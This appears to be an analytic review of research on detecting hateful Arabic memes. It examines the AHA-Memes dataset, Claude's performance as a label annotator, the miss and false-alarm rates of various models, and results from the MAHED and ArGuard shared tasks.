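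The human and Claude differed most on the type of hate. The human chose "slurs" for 29 of the 606 test memes (4.8%), while Claude chose it for six of the 2,143 training memes (0.3%). Each meme has only one type, so Claude could have put some slurs under "mocking", but it also used that label less often than the human. Claude labelled 85% of the training memes as humour, while the human gave that label to 55% of the test memes.

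These counts don't show whether the human or Claude was right. The gap in the instructions may have led the human to label too many memes as hateful. But AHA-Memes had three human annotators who agreed closely, and the best of nine models working from instructions alone found only 46% of the memes they labeled hateful. Claude wasn't among the nine, but it also labeled fewer memes hateful than the human did.

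For anyone considering a model as an annotator, the direction of the errors matters more than the kappa. Random errors partly cancel out in a large training set, but Claude's errors mostly went one way, and a classifier trained on them learns to miss the same memes. The saving was also modest. Kmainasi and colleagues paid about $4,000 for human labels on 5,000 memes, and at that rate, human labels for the 2,455 memes Claude labelled would have cost about $2,000.

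### Training classifiers on Claude's labels

Alam and colleagues trained three classifiers on Claude's labels and tested them against the human's labels. They used AraBERT for text, ConvNeXt for images, and a fusion model that combined the two. In the table below, the first row and the last two columns are not from the paper. Those columns are approximate counts calculated from the reported accuracy and macro-F1.

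| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found (of 154) | Harmless memes flagged (of 452) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not hateful" | 74.6% | 0.427 | 0 | 0 |
| Text | 81.9% | 0.705 | 60 | 16 |
| Image | 77.9% | 0.669 | 62 | 42 |
| Text and image | 76.4% | 0.709 | 100 | 89 |
| Text and image, "balanced" data | 81.7% | 0.709 | 63 | 20 |

The paper describes the text model and the fusion model as performing similarly, which is true of their macro-F1, but they would behave very differently in use. The text model flags memes sparingly, as Claude did, and misses about 60% of the hateful ones. The fusion model finds about two thirds of them, but nearly half of its flags are wrong. A moderation team with people to review the flags would probably prefer the fusion model, while a platform that deleted memes automatically would do less damage with the text model. Both models agree with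 the human about as well as Claude did, with a kappa of roughly 0.42.

To deal with the shortage of hateful memes, the team ran a "balanced" experiment with 500 propaganda and 500 non-propaganda memes. This balanced the wrong label, because the model was learning to recognise hate. The dataset has fewer than 400 hateful memes, so the team could not have selected 500 of them. Macro-F1 stayed the same, and the model went back to missing most of the hateful memes.

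The fusion model was poor at identifying the type of hate, with a macro-F1 of 0.166 and an accuracy of 22.4% (the paper's prose swaps the two figures). Always answering "mocking" would have been right for 31.8% of the hateful test memes. The model had little training data, with only six examples of slurs and five of claims that a group is inferior. Some of the training examples may not have been hateful. The paper counts 212 hateful training memes but lists 223 by type of hate, and the counts in QCRI's release indicate that the ten listed under "other" were labelled not hateful.

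Other teams have since trained on these labels. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *MAHED Shared Task*, reused the memes for a competition with a new test set. Claude had labelled one meme hateful for every nine others, and some entrants repeated the hateful training memes up to nine times, which almost exactly balances the two classes. Seven teams took part, and AlDahoul and Zaki won with a macro-F1 of 0.796, against 0.70 for the organisers' baseline. *MAHED Shared Task* states that native speakers annotated its data with a kappa above 0.85, but this cannot be true of the training memes, because it also explains that language models labelled them.

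## How well do models detect hate in Arabic memes, and what do they miss?

The best single model tested on AHA-Memes, a dataset of Arabic memes labelled for hate, misses about a third of the hateful ones. Models that work from instructions alone miss more. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses 54% and GPT-5 misses 72%. In the memes it misses, Gemini seems to identify the content correctly but treat the attack as a joke.

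Kmainasi and colleagues released AHA-Memes in July 2026. People labelled 5,000 of its memes and judged 1,850 to be hateful. About 66,000 more have silver labels, which Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned and nobody checked. AHA-Memes also records the kind of attack, while AraHarMeme, a 2026 dataset of 5,313 memes from another group, only sorts them into three classes of harmfulness.

### What counts as hateful

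AHA-Memes counts a meme as hateful if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics are religion, caste, race, nationality, ethnicity, immigration status, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, illness and disability. It doesn't count insults that don't target a protected group, however crude, or attacks on groups that themselves promote or commit hate, such as terrorist organisations. The guidelines don't list such organisations, so annotators had to decide which movements qualify, and Arab governments disagree about this.

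The English guidelines list caste where the Arabic ones list sect and social class. This helps explain why the English guidelines give belittling "peasants" as an example of hate, although their definition doesn't mention class.

Annotators gave each hateful meme one or more of seven attack types, or "other" if none fitted.

| Attack type | Meaning | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking | ridiculing or belittling a group | 1,007 |
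| Incitement | calling for harm to a group, openly or by implication | 456 |
| Dehumanization | describing a group as less than human, for example as animals | 347 |
| Slurs | using prejudicial terms for a group | 341 |
| Contempt | expressing intense dislike of a group, as in "Men are trash" | 175 |
| Inferiority | claiming that a group is worth less than others | 103 |
| Exclusion | calling for a group's removal or segregation, as in "Go back to your country" | 17 |

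One mocking meme contrasts Kuwaitis in 2020, who say Egyptians are in Kuwait to serve them, with Kuwaitis in 1990, the year Iraq invaded. The picture conveys the 1990 half of the comparison. The paper lists both Kuwaitis and Egyptians as targets.

Other examples fit the definition less well. One mocks feminists, whom the paper describes as an ideological or social movement, and another is about a girl involved in a viral incident. Both might count as attacks on women, but the paper classifies their targets as "other" instead of gender.

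### Why 37% is not the rate of hate online

The team collected about 71,000 memes from public pages where hateful memes were likely to circulate. A random sample would still have contained few hateful ones, so the team had another model, Gemma 3 12B, label every meme as hateful or not, and used those labels to choose 5,000 for people to annotate.

The 37% figure results from that selection. Among the remaining memes, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled only 0.87% as hateful. Combining the two groups gives about 3.4% for the whole collection, which itself came from hand-picked sources. Because the sample of 5,000 memes was enriched for hate, it cannot represent that collection, although Kmainasi and colleagues call it "balanced and representative".

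Preselection may also distort the test scores. Hateful memes that Gemma missed were less likely to enter the sample, and if other models miss the same ones, they would score lower on unfiltered memes. The sample probably also contains an unusually high share of harmless memes that models tend to misclassify as hateful, which would inflate the false alarm rate. The paper doesn't report how many of the 5,000 memes Gemma had flagged, so the size of these effects is unknown.

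### How many people labelled each meme?

The AHA-Memes annotators were three native Arabic speakers working for an outside company. Their average kappa was 0.91 on whether a meme is hateful, so any two of them agreed on about 96% of the memes. It was 0.75 for attack types and 0.67 for types of harmless meme. Zaghouani and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.51 for hostility toward an out-group in a sample of 100 political memes from ArPoMeme. Clear boundary rules and several rounds of training probably helped the AHA-Memes annotators. Their agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently, but other Arabic speakers might still judge the memes differently.

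It is less clear how much of the dataset all three annotators labelled. Kmainasi and colleagues write that three people annotated it, but they describe only the test set as "triple-annotated", and all three may not have labelled even the whole test set. *ARGUARD SHARED TASK* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on the same 5,000 memes, which split the 1,000 test memes in half. One half resembles the training data, with 1.12 detailed labels per meme and 37.8% of memes hateful, while the other has 1.39 labels per meme and 29.6% hateful.

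The share of hateful memes should be almost the same in every part, because the team split the data to keep it constant. One explanation is that all three annotators labelled the last 500 memes but fewer labelled the rest. Neither paper confirms this, but if it is right, the kappa of 0.91 applies to only a tenth of the dataset.

### How many hateful memes do models miss?

The test set has 337 hateful memes and 663 harmless ones. The last column below is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall, and does not appear in the paper.

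| Model | Training on AHA-Memes | Macro-F1 | Missed per 100 hateful memes | Flagged per 100 harmless memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | fine-tuned | 0.768 | 34 | 13 |
| MARBERTv2 and BEiT, text and image | fine-tuned | 0.724 | 34 | 20 |
| MARBERTv2, text only | fine-tuned | 0.709 | 40 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt V2, image only | fine-tuned | 0.657 | 49 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 0.711 | 54 | 6 |
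| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.643 | 68 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | none | 0.628 | 72 | 3 |
| Gemini Flash | none | 0.499 | 90 | 1 |
| Always "not hateful" | none | 0.399 | 100 | 0 |

(The paper's tables call the Flash model version 3.5, while its description of the experiments says 2.5.)

Models that haven't been fine-tuned flag fewer memes as hateful, but their flags are usually correct. About 85% of GPT-5's flags are correct, compared with 72% for the fine-tuned Qwen. Fine-tuning halves the number of hateful memes that Qwen misses, so Kmainasi and colleagues attribute the low recall more to the lack of fine-tuning than to the type of model.

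Detection also depends on how the prompt is worded. AHA-Memes tested only one definition of hate, so the 2025 MAHED competition offers a better test. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* reports that the winning team gave an untrained GPT-4o-mini three prompts for the 606 memes with human hate labels. The team's averages imply that when told to flag anything derogatory, the model found about 122 of the 154 hateful memes, missing about a fifth, but also flagged 121 harmless ones. When simply asked to classify each meme, it found 66, missing more than half, and wrongly flagged 18.

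The team also tested two ready-made moderation tools. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 4 found half of the 154 hateful memes, and OpenAI's moderation tool found about 19. The test was hard for OpenAI's tool because its hate category covers only text.

ArPoMeme also suggests that models can sometimes catch most attacks. Without training for this task, Qwen3-VL-8B found 68% of the memes that people had labelled hostile to an out-group, though about half of its flags were wrong. Zaghouani and colleagues report that the model often mistook satire for hostility, which is a broader category than hate.

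### Attacks mistaken for jokes

Kmainasi and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes from a version of the test in which it wrote out its reasoning in Arabic. In the hateful memes it missed, Gemini recognised the image template and interpreted the dialect correctly, but treated implicit sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks as humour or satire. Its false alarms were offensive jokes in dialect that the annotators had judged not hateful. The researchers don't report how many mistakes they read, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

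The models' other answers support this explanation. In a separate test, each model chose detailed labels from a list that included "mocking" as a type of hate. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied that label to 465 memes, but when asked directly whether each meme was hateful, it answered yes for only about 197. It therefore labeled at least 268 or so memes as mocking a group but not as hateful. GPT-5 and Gemini Flash were inconsistent in the same way, though less often. Counting a meme as hateful whenever a model assigns it any attack type, such as mocking, might catch more hate but also cause many more false alarms. The team didn't report trying this.

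The models' instructions defined hate broadly. Slurs, calls for violence and dehumanizing comparisons counted as hateful even in jokes, and so did attacks on political groups, which the annotators' definition does not include.

Gemini may not understand every Arabic dialect well. Gemini 3.1 Pro classed 86% of the silver-labelled memes as Egyptian and only 0.2% as Maghrebi, the Arabic of north-west Africa. If the 5,000 memes have a similar mix, the test is mainly evidence that Gemini understands Egyptian. Poor text extraction also remains a problem for some systems. In MAHED, Zaghouani and colleagues attribute 28% of the errors on multimodal content to OCR noise.

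Kmainasi and colleagues also report that longer text makes memes harder to judge. Gemini Flash's error rate rises from 26% for short texts to 38% for those over 120 characters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rises only from 22% to 26%. But hateful memes have longer text on average, and nearly all of Flash's errors are hateful memes it missed, so its error rate would rise with length even if long memes were no harder to understand.

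Models are much worse at identifying the type of attack. The highest macro-F1 is 0.358, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with written reasoning in English, and the fine-tuned Qwen scores 0.334. These averages cover ten labels, including humour, sarcasm and "other", so they only partly measure how well models identify attack types. Exclusion counts for a tenth of the score despite having only three test examples.

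### Examples and written reasoning

Adding examples to the prompt helped, if they resembled the meme in question. For each test meme, the team ranked the training memes by similarity of text and of image, then combined the two rankings:

score = 1 / (60 + text rank) + 1 / (60 + image rank)

The prompt included the memes with the highest scores, with their correct labels. Five such examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 from 0.643 to 0.708 and reduced its misses from 68 to 55 per 100. Five random examples raised macro-F1 only to 0.648, so most of the gain came from choosing similar memes. A single example made the model worse, even when it was a close match. The team tested this only on two sizes of Qwen, so it is unknown whether examples would help Gemini or GPT-5.

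Asking models to write out their reasoning made little difference. When the models reasoned in Arabic about whether a meme was hateful, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.711 to 0.726 and GPT-5's from 0.628 to 0.647, while Gemini Flash's fell from 0.499 to 0.493. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that writing in Arabic can introduce errors in weaker models, but a drop of 0.006 on 1,000 memes is too small to show that.

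### ArGuard

The six AHA-Memes researchers and two colleagues then ran ArGuard, a competition with one track on hateful memes and another on harmful prompts to language models. Across both tracks, 35 teams took part in the final evaluation. Teams in the meme track trained on 4,500 labelled memes and were tested on 500 whose labels were hidden. People had labelled the training memes, unlike in MAHED.

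The best of 16 entries in the task of classifying memes as hateful or not scored 0.823. This was higher than the best score in MAHED (0.796), though the two tests used different memes. The winners, Lipinski and Makarov, used a weighted average of predictions from 22 models. Eighteen were based on Qwen3-VL, processed both image and text, and together had 85% of the weight. The other four were Arabic text models. The reported accuracy and macro-F1 imply that the system missed about 18 of every 100 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 14 of every 100 non-hateful ones.

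That is much better than the 34 missed by the single Qwen model in AHA-Memes, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the winners could train on more memes and the final test covered only half of the AHA-Memes test set. The next three entries scored between 0.787 and 0.790.

Alam and colleagues report that all 16 entries beat the baseline, an AraBERT model with a macro-F1 of 0.678. However, the baseline's four scores across the two meme tasks exactly match AraBERT's scores in the AHA-Memes paper. The baseline scores were almost certainly measured on the 1,000-meme test set, not the 500 memes used to test the entries. The entries can still be compared fairly with each other, but their lead over the baseline is uncertain.

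Ahmed Younis achieved the best score for detailed labels, 0.419. He started from MemeLens, a model that an overlapping team had trained on many meme datasets, and averaged eight versions of it. He also set a separate cut-off for each label because the final test had fewer hateful memes and more humour than the training data.

Attaching image features to a text model seems to add little, but a model that processes text and images together can use the picture. Khelili and Abdeli (2026), in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, combined MARBERTv2 with image features from CLIP and scored 0.760 at classifying memes as hateful or not. Two teams that used MARBERTv2 on the text alone scored 0.770 and 0.762. The three best systems all used Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on text and images, and the winners' Qwen models scored eight points higher than their text models.

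AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, took a simpler approach, training small classifiers on feature vectors from Gemini, OpenAI and Gemma models. Their entry came fifth, with a score of 0.771.

These results are a poor guide to how well the strongest current models perform. Kmainasi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce the silver labels but didn't test it against the human labels. One ArGuard team adapted Gemma 4, among other models, and submitted entries that scored 0.761 and 0.737, but it's unclear from the overview which models produced those entries.

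### Moderation, over-flagging and misuse

Kmainasi and colleagues intend AHA-Memes for research and safer content moderation. They warn that models can miss harmful content or flag legitimate content, and call for human oversight, clear documentation and continued monitoring. Alam and colleagues say that systems trained on the ArGuard data should not act as automated moderators.

Over-flagging is a bigger problem than it appears from the test scores, because hateful memes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 memes were hateful, close to the rate in the silver labels, the fine-tuned Qwen would find 66 of them at its AHA-Memes error rates. It would also wrongly flag about 1,300 others, so 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. GPT-5 would wrongly flag only about 250 but find just 28 of the hateful memes. Real false alarms would probably be fewer, since everyday jokes should be easier to classify correctly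 than preselected memes. A platform that deleted every flagged meme would still remove a lot of legitimate humour, especially crude jokes in dialect. If it used the AHA-Memes prompt, it might also treat ridicule of a political party as hate.

The AHA-Memes paper mentions the risk of misuse without describing it. Someone could, for example, use the labelled memes to produce new hateful ones or to learn which attacks escape detection. The team says it limits privacy and misuse risks by releasing text, labels, metadata and references to the images. AHA-Memes is public for non-commercial research, but researchers must apply for ArGuard's harmful prompts and fill in a request form for ArPoMeme.

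Kmainasi and colleagues also state that they neither collect nor release personal information. That is hard to reconcile with the meme about the girl in the viral incident, because people who know the story could still identify her.
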